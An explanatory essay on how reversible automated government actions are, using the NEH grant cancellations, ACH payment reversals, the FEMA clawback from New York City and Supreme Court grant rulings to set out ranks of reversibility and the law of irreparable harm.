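# Which automated government actions can be undone: payments, firings, disclosed data and detention

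## Automated government action and the problem of acting before review

An automated government action is an official act that software selects, decides or carries out. Such acts include paying or stopping a benefit, dismissing an employee, passing a file to another agency and ordering someone's detention. Some of the software applies rules that a programmer wrote years ago, some compares two lists, and a growing share relies on artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn their task from examples. In each case, the software performs a step that a person used to perform, usually much faster.

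Speed is a large part of the appeal of automated government action, but it also means that an action can take effect before anyone reviews it. Protection against official error depends on somebody, such as a supervisor, an appeals office or a judge, checking what an agency is doing. A mistake caught before the action takes effect does little harm, but one caught afterwards has to be undone, and how well that can be done varies widely with the kind of action.

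### From data to effect

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a law lecture on AI and presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) described government AI as a three-stage pipeline of data collection, analysis, and execution. A fourth stage follows for the person subject to the action: the effect, which any later correction has to address.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, is one example. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, searched the agency's existing grants for work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them used the chatbot ChatGPT to identify such grants. According to the Miami Herald, he later testified that he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and did not know how the chatbot interpreted it. ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet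 along with recommendations from the agency's own staff.

ChatGPT sorted the grants, which made the policy quick to apply, but people set the policy and cancelled the grants. The acting chair cancelled them based on information from subordinates, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that DOGE officials had held the decisive authority, though no statute gave it to them. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received near-identical termination notices, covering over $100 million.

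Within days, the effects had spread to employers and institutions that had never dealt with DOGE. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor with a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft, alleges that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on $30,000 of NEH money.

ChatGPT served here as a classifier, a program that puts a label on each item. Other kinds of software take over different parts of the work:

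- A matching script compares records in two databases, say a payment roll and a register of deaths, and flags the names that appear in both. It replaces the clerk who would have looked them up, and it will confuse two people with the same name unless somebody has told it how to tell them apart.
- A rules engine applies written conditions to a case and returns a result, such as a monthly benefit or a cut-off date. It replaces the caseworker's calculation.
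- An AI classifier replaces a judgment that nobody has reduced to rules. It need not be sophisticated. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health risk score that runs on logistic regression, an old statistical formula for turning a person's data into a probability.
- An AI agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out through other software. It can replace people in the decision and the execution together, which leaves nobody in between to notice that something looks odd.

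### How much AI the federal government uses

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, publishes the combined inventory, which is the best public count. The 2025 inventory, last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447, NASA 425, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) 367. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes VA uses ranging from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits.

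The total was 69% higher than a year earlier and five times the 2023 figure, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of this growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many entries are also only plans. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) put the number in operation or on trial at 1,818, about half the total.

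The 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact" matter most here. OMB applies this label to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on such things as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The VA has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that lacks minimum safeguards, which include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. Yet Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. The safeguards may exist even where the information is missing, but an outsider often cannot tell whether a person harmed by a decision can appeal it.

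The inventory probably understates the government's use of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the count omits AI deployed through DOGE, so it would not include the use of ChatGPT in terminating humanities grants. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list every use of common commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact. Agencies also decided that 110 uses that OMB's criteria presume to be high-impact were not, often on the grounds that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine when software informs a human who then decides. In the grant terminations, for example, it is unclear whether the principal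 basis was ChatGPT's output, the spreadsheet, or the judgment of the officials who read it.

The number of "uses" is also a poor measure of harm, because one entry may affect a handful of files and another a million payments. The inventory covers only AI, so a simple matching script may have large effects without being listed.

### How a court stops an action

Someone who believes a federal agency has acted unlawfully, and who cannot resolve the dispute with the agency, can sue. The suit begins with a complaint, a document that sets out the facts, the legal claims and what the plaintiff wants from the court. After the complaint is filed, the agency can continue the action unless a judge orders otherwise or a statute imposes a pause.

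The quickest order available is a temporary restraining order, which freezes matters for a short time. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a judge can grant one without waiting for the other side's response only if sworn facts show that "immediate and irreparable injury" will happen before the other side can respond. The court must then hold a hearing on longer-lasting relief as soon as possible.

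That longer-lasting relief is the preliminary injunction, an order that halts or compels an action while the case is going on. The government must have notice of the request. The judge considers whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and whether the balance of hardship and the public interest favor an injunction. The parties then exchange evidence, and the court issues a final judgment, sometimes without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. As a remedy, the court may declare the action void, order the agency to reverse it, or award money where the law allows. The losing side can then appeal.

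Irreparable harm is harm that the final judgment could not adequately repair. A judge asked to block a policy early in a case has not yet heard all of it and may block a lawful policy, so she needs a reason to act before the final judgment. She has one if the plaintiff would by then have lost something that no judgment can return, but not if money awarded at the end would fully compensate the plaintiff. The test has its critics, but under it a judge has to predict whether the harm can be reversed before deciding whether to block the policy.

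A minor dispute in the humanities case illustrates the reasoning. After the grantees won, their lawyers worried that the agency would pay out all the grant money before the court ruled on legal fees, leaving no fund from which to collect them. The judge agreed in August 2026 that this would be irreparable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The lawyers had asked her to hold back 15% of each disbursement, but she limited the hold to the 2.5% needed to prevent that loss, partly because scholars could not use the money while it was held.

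The main case took rather longer:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1–3 April 2025 | Termination notices go out |
| May 2025 | Grantees and scholarly associations file complaints |
| 25 July 2025 | The judge grants a preliminary injunction in part |
| 7 May 2026 | Final judgment and permanent injunction |
| 6 July 2026 | The government appeals |

The first of those court orders suspended the terminations for the whole group and barred the agency from giving the money to anyone else, which kept the funds available for a later judgment. It did not order the agency to pay, because the judge thought only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, could do that.

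A court can revive a grant, but it cannot restore the particular year that someone had arranged her job around. Valerie Orlando's stipend was for research in the summer of 2025, with payment due in June, but the injunction came in late July. Five of the individual plaintiffs had year-long grants, and for four of them the year, as originally scheduled, had ended before the final judgment. Kadetsky's year ended one week before it.

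### When the action outruns the court

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published in May 2026, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter worry that AI will make it much more common for the government to act before a court can review the action. They hypothesize that better AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts unless someone deliberately counteracts this effect. One reason is that AI systems can decide and act very quickly and in coordination, so an agency could finish what it set out to do before a judge could forbid it. The people it injured would then have to depend on remedies after the fact, which are harder to win, especially against the federal government, and "may be completely inadequate."

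Replacing civil servants with AI systems would make the problem of acting before review worse. Civil servants sometimes refuse an unlawful order or tell a reporter about it, and AI systems, by default, would do neither. Without those employees, an unlawful action could happen faster and stay secret, and people can't ask a court to stop an action they haven't heard of.

In his earlier lecture, Rozenshtein described two hypothetical extreme cases. In the first, military software detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 in the morning, chooses a counterattack and disables foreign networks before an officer learns of it at 3:51. In the second, a system finds every visa overstay in the country and generates an enforcement action for each. The second seems more useful here because it depends on volume rather than split-second timing.

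O'Keefe and colleagues cite no case of AI outpacing a court in this way, and they say that state-of-the-art AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works. Governments adopt software slowly, which Brookings blames on a shortage of technical staff, a cautious culture, and awkward procurement and budget rules. But the humanities case suggests that an agency doesn't need advanced AI to act before a judge does. With a chatbot, a spreadsheet and three days of form letters, the agency in that case acted about sixteen weeks ahead of the judge. Better AI would let an agency do this in more cases at once, with fewer people.

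At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted to keep humans in the loop. Neither man speaks for the whole government, but reversibility starts to matter when officials monitor AI tools and receive reports afterwards. That arrangement works well enough if someone can undo the actions reported.

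The people raising the alarm about automated government action accept much of the case for speed. Rozenshtein calls himself "the farthest thing from an AI skeptic" and expects faster service, better compliance and less bias. Software that treats identical cases identically may be fairer than thousands of officials who don't. Some tasks make sense only at machine speed. By his account, federal cybersecurity systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests, and they would be no defence if a human had to approve each one. Delay also harms people. An extra month of checking hurts a family waiting for a benefit it is owed just as surely as a wrongful cutoff hurts a family already receiving one, and the waiting family may have a harder time finding a lawyer to challenge the delay.

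A general instruction to slow down would therefore be a poor answer. O'Keefe and colleagues instead ask when the friction of human decision-making is worth preserving, and how courts can keep early relief effective when the government acts faster than judicial procedure. The answers depend on the particular action. Grant money can stay frozen in an account for a year while lawyers argue, but a firing, a data disclosure or a detention may be harder to correct after that long. Which automated actions can a government undo, what would that take, and what harm would remain after the best possible correction? Should the answers determine how long an action must wait before it takes effect, and what kind of check must happen in the meantime?

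## What it means to undo an action

When officials say they have reversed a decision, they may mean only that a clerk has changed a database entry. A lawyer may mean that a court has declared the decision void. The person affected probably wants her life to be as it was before the decision. An agency can achieve one of these without coming close to the others.

Suppose Maria sells ice cream from a van. Her city licence gives her a particular pitch beside a lake. On 1 June a script that compares licence holders with people who owe the city large fines wrongly matches her with another woman of the same name and cancels her licence. No official looks at the match. On 1 September the city admits the mistake. Maria would normally have earned $18,000 over the summer, but earned $5,000 working in a shop instead.

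### Five senses of "undoing"

The city could have stopped the action. If an official had checked the match before the script acted on it, the cancellation would never have taken effect. If one had noticed the mistake on 1 July, Maria would have lost one month instead of three. Stopping an action prevents future harm but doesn't repair past harm. Lawyers recognize this difference. The American Law Institute's *Torts* project, which restates the law on civil wrongs, covers both injunctions against threatened or continuing wrongs and injunctions that reverse the effects of completed ones.

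Annulment declares the cancellation of Maria's licence legally void. It may clear her record and help her to sue, but it does not by itself update the police's list of licence holders. If her name is still missing from that list, an officer at the lakeside will still tell her to move on.

Restoration puts Maria in the position she would have held without the cancellation. This takes more than returning her to where she stood on 31 May, because by September she would have had a licence, a pitch, her regular customers and a summer's earnings. Giving back the licence does not restore the pitch, the customers or the earnings.

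The city could also supply an equivalent, a substitute of roughly the same kind. It might add three months to the end of her licence or offer her a pitch at a different lake. An equivalent can be worth less than what she lost. If the extra months run from December to February, they match the loss in length but are worth very little to someone who sells ice cream.

Compensation is money or another benefit given for a loss that the city does not restore. Here the obvious sum is $13,000, the difference between what Maria would have earned and what she did earn. Money works well for this part of her loss because the loss was money. It works less well for the loss of customers who have got used to another van.

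The city might do any one of these without the others. It could annul the cancellation and pay nothing, or pay Maria to settle the dispute while insisting it had been right.

### What restoration requires

Restoration is possible only if the city can identify the person, the thing taken still exists, someone with authority controls it, and the person can still use it.

The city can easily identify Maria because she complained. But if the script had cancelled two hundred other licences the same day and kept no record of the matches it relied on, the city would struggle to work out which cancellations were mistakes. Some of the people affected might never learn that they had reason to complain.

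A licence is an entry in a register, so the city can recreate it at will. But if the city has leased the pitch to another vendor for five years, the pitch still exists and the licensing office cannot return it without breaking the lease. The humanities grantees faced a similar problem of authority. The money was still there, but the judge thought that only another court could order the agency to pay it. If Maria sold her van in July to cover the rent, getting her licence back in September does not put her back in business.

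These conditions stop holding at different times. The register entry can still be corrected years later, the pitch is available until the city leases it, and Maria can keep the van until she runs out of savings. A mistake that the city could have fully corrected in the first week may be only partly correctable by the third month, even though the software has done nothing further.

### Residual harm, reversal cost and three ranks

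Residual harm is the harm that remains after the best available correction. Reversal cost is the money, time and labour that the correction takes, whoever bears it.

Suppose the best the city can do for Maria is to restore her licence, negotiate the return of her pitch and pay her $13,000. This takes ten hours of officials' time, two hearings and a lawyer who charges $4,000. The officials' time, the hearings and the lawyer's fee are all reversal costs, even if Maria pays the lawyer herself. The $13,000 is best counted separately, because it moves a loss from Maria to the city's taxpayers without using up anyone's labour. The residual harm includes the customers who never come back, three months of worry and the loss of the last summer that Maria's daughter had planned to work in the van before leaving home.

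Whether a loss counts as residual harm depends on whether compensation is available, even if nobody pays it. If the city could pay Maria the $13,000 she lost but refuses, the loss is not residual harm, because it could still be corrected. But if the law gives nobody the power to pay her, compensation is not available and the $13,000 counts as residual harm. A legislature could therefore make an action more reversible by changing the law on who can claim compensation.

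Residual harm and reversal cost together give three ranks:

| Rank | Residual harm after the best correction | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readily reversible | Slight | Low, as with a routine fix by a clerk |
| Reversible only by costly process | Slight | High, as with litigation or months of staff time |
| Never reversible | Serious, whatever anyone spends | Any |

"Slight" and "serious" call for judgment, and people will disagree about borderline cases. The rank also depends on how long the action lasts. If the city cancels Maria's licence at midnight and restores it by eight in the morning, the cancellation is readily reversible. After three months, correcting it probably takes a costly process, assuming her business survives and any remaining harm is fairly minor. If the cancellation destroys a business she spent twenty years building, much of the harm may be permanent.

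The number of mistakes also affects how readily they can be undone. The city can easily spare ten hours of official time to correct one mistake, but correcting 10,000 would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work for one person. A script could make that many mistakes in an afternoon. The city is limited by its reversal capacity, the number of wrongful actions it can correct in a given time. When the queue is long, people near the end of it suffer more harm while they wait, so a mistake that is readily reversible on its own may not be when the city makes it in bulk.

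### Lost options and irreplaceable things

"Never reversible" can mean two different things. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguished the loss of future options from the loss of something that nothing else can replace. He applied the distinction to forests, species and the climate, then extended it to public health and medicine in *Irreversibility* (2010).

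The idea of lost options comes from economics. In an example that Sunstein takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still choose logging next year, but after clear-cutting they cannot choose wilderness. Logging therefore removes the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it can be a reason to wait. Ordinary business spending can also be irreversible in this sense. A company cannot recover what it spends on advertising, and it can recover only part of what it spends on office equipment, which resells for less than it cost.

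A decision can also become hard to reverse without any physical obstacle. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought officials were less likely to abandon a project once it was well under way, partly for psychological reasons. An agency that acts before studying the effects may therefore become much less willing to change course, even though it still has the legal power to do so.

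The idea of irreplaceable loss comes from environmental ethics. People who call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible mean that the loss is large and expensive, and also that tigers have a kind of value that no sum of money or other animal can match. That value is still finite, and people routinely limit what they will pay to protect tigers. Maria might likewise have agreed in May to give up the summer with her daughter for $20,000. If the city pays her that amount in September, she may accept it as fair, but she will still have missed the summer with her daughter.

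Sunstein (2018) writes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some losses are irreparable because what can be done is not enough to make up for them, and that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. This makes it harder for an official to decide on a payment.

The two kinds of loss affect an action's rank differently. A lost option often adds to the reversal cost. For example, the city can get Maria's pitch back by buying out the new vendor's lease, so the reversal cost includes the price of the buyout. An irreplaceable loss counts as residual harm. If it is serious, the action belongs in the never-reversible rank, even if a clerk can do the paperwork in five minutes.

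### Is every act irreversible?

Time runs in one direction, so in a sense nobody can undo anything. Sunstein raises this problem himself. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody can use that land for something else that May, even if a later government tears the highway up. By the same reasoning, the overnight cancellation permanently deprived Maria of eight licensed hours.

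Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. Every act is irreversible by definition if the description is narrow enough to include the exact hour. People who worry about irreversible harm mean a lasting change for the worse that is large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people take no special precautions against it. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect.

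This seems right, and it is enough to defend the ranking. Time passes after every action, so that alone cannot distinguish them, but actions differ in how much value is lost with the time. Maria did not need her licence between midnight and eight in the morning, but she earned most of her year's income from June to August. The objection does rule out reading "readily reversible" to mean that no harm remains.

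The city would naturally describe what happened as a suspension it has since lifted, while Maria would say she lost her summer. Both descriptions are accurate, but the city's leaves out nearly everything it cannot give back. A fair ranking has to start from what the person would have done with the time.

### When is money enough?

Courts have long had their own test of whether a loss can be repaired. *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025) explains that medieval England had two systems of courts. The law courts mostly awarded money, while the courts of equity could order people to do things or stop doing them. The courts of equity would not issue such an order, called an injunction, if the law courts could provide an adequate remedy. An "irreparable injury" was one that money could not adequately repair. American judges still use the phrase, although the federal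 courts merged the two systems long ago.

*The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (Laycock 1990) and a later book of the same name argue that the rule no longer decides cases. *"The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule" in Canada* (Crerar 1998) reports that Laycock examined some 1,400 American cases for the book. Laycock concluded that judges recite the rule but rarely refuse an injunction on the ground that money would be enough, since money is "almost never adequate". He found four kinds of loss that courts accept as irreparable, and Maria could claim all of them: her lakeside pitch is unique, setting up elsewhere would be very inconvenient, her lost goodwill is difficult to value, and the city has insulted her dignity by treating her as a debtor.

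Laycock thought the test could be satisfied in so many ways that the words "irreparable injury" explained nothing. He argued that courts refused injunctions for other reasons, such as the burden on the defendant or the public, and he wanted them to state those reasons openly. Under his approach, a plaintiff who had proved her case would normally get the thing itself, and the defendant would have to show why she should get money instead.

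Laycock's evidence supports treating compensation as second best. But it also means that a judge calling a loss "irreparable" is weak evidence that the action is never reversible, because some of the losses on Laycock's list are merely troublesome to repair. A court might call Maria's loss of her pitch irreparable even though the city could get the pitch back by buying out a lease, which would make the action reversible by costly process.

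The rule has also lasted longer than the title suggests. In *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, Bray (2015) counted eleven recent cases that drew a firm line between money and other remedies, and deeply entrenched the requirement that money be inadequate before a court grants another remedy. One of them, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), made irreparable injury a separate part of the test for permanent injunctions. Boudreaux complains that some courts now read "irreparable" as "significant" and refuse injunctions even against polluters who are still breaking the law. Laycock's claim that courts rarely refuse injunctions may describe the cases before 1991 better than those since 2006.

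Laycock treated preliminary injunctions differently because judges rule on them before either side has proved its case. At the end of a case, the judge knows that the city wronged Maria and only has to choose the remedy. In June, the judge would have heard less evidence and had less time to think, and under those conditions, Laycock wrote, "the court is more likely to err". A requirement of irreparable harm is therefore useful at that stage.

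The test is also stricter early in a case, because the harm must be one that no remedy in the final judgment could repair, not just one that money couldn't. Maria's lost earnings probably fail this test, because she can add them up in September and claim them if the law allows it. The collapse of her business might pass. In an April 2026 contract dispute between drug companies, the Third Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained that a loss that can be calculated later does not normally count as irreparable, but it recognized an exception when changes to a market would make the loss impossible to calculate.

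Brooks (2023) disagrees about what makes the early stage special. He argues that judges are often uncertain, and that a preliminary ruling is different because the court will get to reconsider it. In his view, the court should therefore give weight to keeping its options open. This brings the law close to Sunstein's economic idea of irreversibility. It can also be combined with Laycock's concern about error, since a judge who may be wrong has more reason to want a second chance.

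Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, similarly thinks that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to protect the remedies that a court may need later. For example, an order forbidding a company to publish a rival's trade secret is useless once the secret is out. An injunction may also do irreparable harm to the defendant. Bray would count only the harms to either side that a final judgment could not repair, and weigh them by how likely each side is to win.

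Either side can sometimes reduce the other's irreparable harm by putting up money in advance. Federal rules call for a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which can pay the defendant's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. Bray describes a less familiar arrangement in which the defendant posts a bond and continues the disputed action, and the bond can pay the plaintiff's losses if she wins. If the defendant's bond is large enough, it could make an injunction unnecessary, but only where money can compensate for the loss.

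## Getting back money the government has paid out

A mistaken payment should be among the easiest automated government actions to undo, because money is replaceable and there are records of where it went. Whether the government recovers it depends mostly on how the payment was sent, how soon someone notices the mistake, and who received it.

### How a payment leaves, and the five days afterwards

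Most federal payments travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that also carries salaries and household bills. A payment goes through four steps:

1. The agency approves the payment and certifies to the Treasury that it is due.
2. The Treasury's payments office, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, puts it in an electronic file with many others and sends the file to the Federal Reserve.
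3. On the settlement date, the Federal Reserve moves the money from the Treasury's account to the recipient's bank.
4. The bank credits the recipient.

Software does nearly everything after the first step, and sometimes the first step as well. The agency can withdraw a payment until the file goes out. After settlement it needs a reversal, an instruction to the receiving bank to send the money back. According to *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a guide from Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, the sender has five banking days after settlement and can reverse a payment only to correct specific errors. Nacha has widened the list of permitted errors but has not lengthened the five days. The list covers mistakes in sending a payment, such as paying twice, paying the wrong person or paying the wrong amount, so an agency cannot reverse a payment just because it later decides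 it should not have paid.

A reversal takes little work when it succeeds. If a program sends 10,000 benefit payments twice on a Friday night, the agency can send one reversing file the following week without examining each case. But the receiving bank does not have to process the reversal, and it can refuse if the account no longer holds enough money. People who live from one benefit payment to the next may well have spent the money by then.

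Payments sent through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent transfers, and FedNow, its newer service for instant payments, are final on arrival. The Federal Reserve Board (2021) proposed requiring a bank that accepts a FedNow payment to make the money available to its customer immediately, and the Board issued the final rules for the service a year later (Federal Reserve Board, 2022). The law firm McGlinchey describes FedNow payments as irrevocable and lists the Bureau of the Fiscal Service among the participants at launch. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) include a "Return Request" message, so an agency that has paid the wrong person can ask for the money back but cannot insist on it. Moving a benefit from ACH to FedNow would get help to families sooner but make a wrongful payment harder to undo, even if the agency's way of deciding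 who qualifies stayed the same.

### Benefits paid after a death

Pensions and other recurring benefits often keep arriving after the recipient dies. The Treasury recovers these payments through a separate procedure called reclamation, which can reach back much further than five days. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, the agency has 120 days to start after it first knows, or should know, of the death. The Treasury then sends the bank a notice. According to a legal memo published by the financial newsletter Notes on the Crises, a bank that is slow to answer gets a follow-up notice about the 30-day limit for responding, and if it doesn't respond adequately in time, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service takes the full amount from the bank's own account at the Federal Reserve.

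This works because the government can collect from the bank. The Treasury doesn't first have to find the person who withdrew the money, who may be a relative who has already spent it on the funeral. EPayResources' *Federal Reclamation Entries When RDFIs Take Loss* (2026), a training course for bank staff, explains that the bank, not the dead person's estate, owes the money to the agency. A bank that did not know of the death can limit what it owes if it answers on time. The bank agreed to these terms by accepting the recurring payments. The government may therefore be able to reverse a payment to a dead pensioner easily, but the bank bears much of the cost of reversing it and sometimes the loss itself.

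If the death record is wrong, for example because a matching script confused a living pensioner with a dead one of the same name, the same efficient procedure takes money from someone who was entitled to it.

### Collecting a debt

Once the government can no longer reverse or reclaim a payment, it has to collect the money as a debt. It usually starts with a letter that demands repayment, states the sum and the reason, and gives the recipient a chance to dispute it. If the recipient doesn't pay, the government can often deduct the debt from later payments to the same recipient, which is called offset. Under the general rules for federal grants, an agency can begin offset if the debt is still unpaid 90 days after the demand. The Treasury also runs a central program in which software compares a list of overdue debts with outgoing federal payments and withholds money when it finds a match. The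 last resort is a lawsuit, which is expensive for both sides and recovers little from someone who has no money left.

Offset makes a state one of the safest recipients for the government to pay, because the state will still exist next year and will still expect federal money for roads, schools and health care. A large university is similarly safe. Recovering money from a small charity that ran entirely on one grant is harder, because the charity may have spent the money on wages and have no other income to repay it.

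A pensioner is easy to find and receives a payment every month, so the government can almost certainly recover an overpayment by reducing later payments, if it is willing to leave her with less money for rent and groceries. Recovering it slowly does less harm, but she may die before the debt is paid. A fraudster, by contrast, may claim benefits under a stolen name, move the money through several accounts and disappear, leaving no later payment to reduce. The demand letter may even go to the person whose name was stolen. Criminals used stolen identities to collect unemployment benefits on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, when states were under pressure to pay quickly. For this kind of fraud, a check before payment is much more useful than a right to recover the money afterwards.

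An agency has good reason not to pursue a small overpayment if recovering it would cost more than the money owed, such as $400 of staff time to recover $300. A program that overpays a million people by $300 each can therefore lose $300 million, because no single overpayment is worth the staff time to recover.

### The New York City clawback

The ACH reversal is the easiest of these recoveries to make and also the easiest to misuse. On 4 February 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid New York City $80,481,861.42 for sheltering migrants whom the Department of Homeland Security had released. A week later, at 4:03 p.m., the federal government reversed the full payment, according to the City of New York's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). By the city's dates, this was the fifth banking day after the payment, the last day on which a reversal was possible.

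Officials chose to reverse the payment, and the bank network carried out the reversal automatically. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, announced the next day that she had "clawed back the full payment". The Associated Press (2025) reported that the money came from two grants, of $59 million and $21.5 million. The city comptroller, Brad Lander, said that nobody in his office had known the federal government had access to the account.

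According to the city, none of the errors that allow a payment to be taken back had occurred. FEMA had paid the right recipient the right amount, once, after reviewing and approving the city's expenses. The government explained its concerns in a letter a week after it took the money back. The letter cited media reports of crime and gang activity at the Roosevelt Hotel, one of the shelters, and asked for information about the grants. The city says it had already supplied most of this information, and that FEMA officials had visited the hotel twice the previous September without finding criminal activity. In court, the government said it had withheld the funds in line with the grant rules. FEMA ended the whole program on 1 April.

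Reversing an unlawful payment within the five-day window may save an agency years of collection. The case for doing so is strongest when the recipient is likely to vanish or go bankrupt. New York was not going to vanish, and it had plenty of federal payments still to come. FEMA could have sent the city a demand, considered its answer and deducted the money from later payments if the answer was poor. The city would then have had a chance to reply before losing $80 million.

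A clawback is itself wrongful when the original payment was valid and the government uses a tool for correcting errors to reverse a decision it now dislikes. The official who orders it may sincerely think the payment was a mistake, so the rules have to define which mistakes justify a clawback. If the city's account is right, those rules existed and the government ignored them.

The reversal also meant that the city had to sue. It asked for a temporary restraining order to get the money back, but the judge refused in March 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The City of New York v. Trump*, she found that the city had not shown irreparable harm because the funds remained "obligated", meaning that the government had formally committed them to the city. Newsday reported that a government lawyer had told her the money would be available after the lawsuit unless Congress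 revoked it. The city later alleged that the official spending database had shown the commitments as zero since mid-February. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

FEMA's finance chief, Mary Comans, lost her job in the dispute over these payments. In July 2026, a judge ruled against her firing (Parks, 2026, *Judge rules against Trump's firing of FEMA CFO*).

### Grant money that may not come back

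Six weeks after the New York clawback, the administration told the Supreme Court that it was unlikely to recover certain education grants once it had paid them. That claim can be reconciled with the clawback, because a payment can be reversed only within a few days and only for certain errors. But what the government calls "unrecoverable" depends heavily on the payment and the recipient.

In February 2025, the Education Department cancelled more than 100 grants for training teachers, using letters that differed only in the addressee, grant number and date. Eight states sued, and a district judge temporarily restored the grants in those states. On 4 April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court suspended his order by five votes to four, three days before it was due to expire.

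The majority thought that the district judge probably lacked the power to order payment, since claims for money under a contract with the United States belong in the Court of Federal Claims. It then compared the harm on each side. No grantee had promised to return the money if the government won, and the judge had not required a bond. The states had said they could afford to keep their programs running, and if they won, they could sue for whatever the government had wrongly withheld. If they chose to close the programs instead, the majority thought they would have caused that harm themselves.

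In August the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had cancelled grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities. About $783 million was at stake, according to Alabama Public Radio (2025). In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the majority accepted that losing money is not usually irreparable but made an exception for money that "cannot be recouped". The researchers had not offered to repay the grants, and the majority inferred that they would be unable to because they had said they could not continue without federal funding.

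In both sets of opinions, officials set the policies and staff sent form letters, although Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the education cancellations a "robotic rollout". Neither set describes software choosing which grants to cancel, but an agency that used a chatbot to choose them would face the same question about recovery.

Together the two orders make it hard for a grantee to keep getting paid while its case is pending. The education grantees had enough money to carry on, so waiting would not harm them irreparably. The health researchers could not carry on without the grants, which suggested they could not repay the money later, so paying them would harm the government irreparably. A grantee might get around this by promising to repay or by posting a bond, but only if it has enough money for a court to believe the promise.

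The majority has a point that grantees with no other income are bad prospects for repayment. Jackson replied in the education case that the risk was small, because grantees usually claimed money for expenses they had already incurred, the department could monitor each withdrawal, and nobody had rushed to empty the accounts in the 25 days since the judge's order. She also pointed to laws that let the government recover grant money, and quoted a legal handbook: "In the end, the Government usually gets its money". Tillman reports in *Supreme Court Lets Trump Halt Teacher Grants Cited as DEI* that the remaining grants came to $65 million, and that the states said only a "small fraction" of that might go out before the order expired.

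In the research case, Jackson complained that the government had not even estimated how much it would pay out during the appeal. The lack of an estimate seems to me the weakest part of the majority's reasoning, even if none of the money could be recovered. A court comparing two irrecoverable losses needs to know how large each one is, because an irrecoverable loss can still be small.

### Projects that end in the meantime

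In the education case, the dissenters objected mainly that the Court had stepped in too early, but they also pointed to the harm projects would suffer in the meantime. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that losing the grants had already forced the states to curtail teacher training. Jackson cited Boston's public schools, which had dismissed several full-time employees; the College of New Jersey, which had cancelled the rest of its teacher-residency program; and California State University, which had ended support for 26 enrolled students. She also disputed that the states had promised to carry on as before. In her reading, they had said at most that they would have to spend their own money or accept a shortage of qualified teachers.

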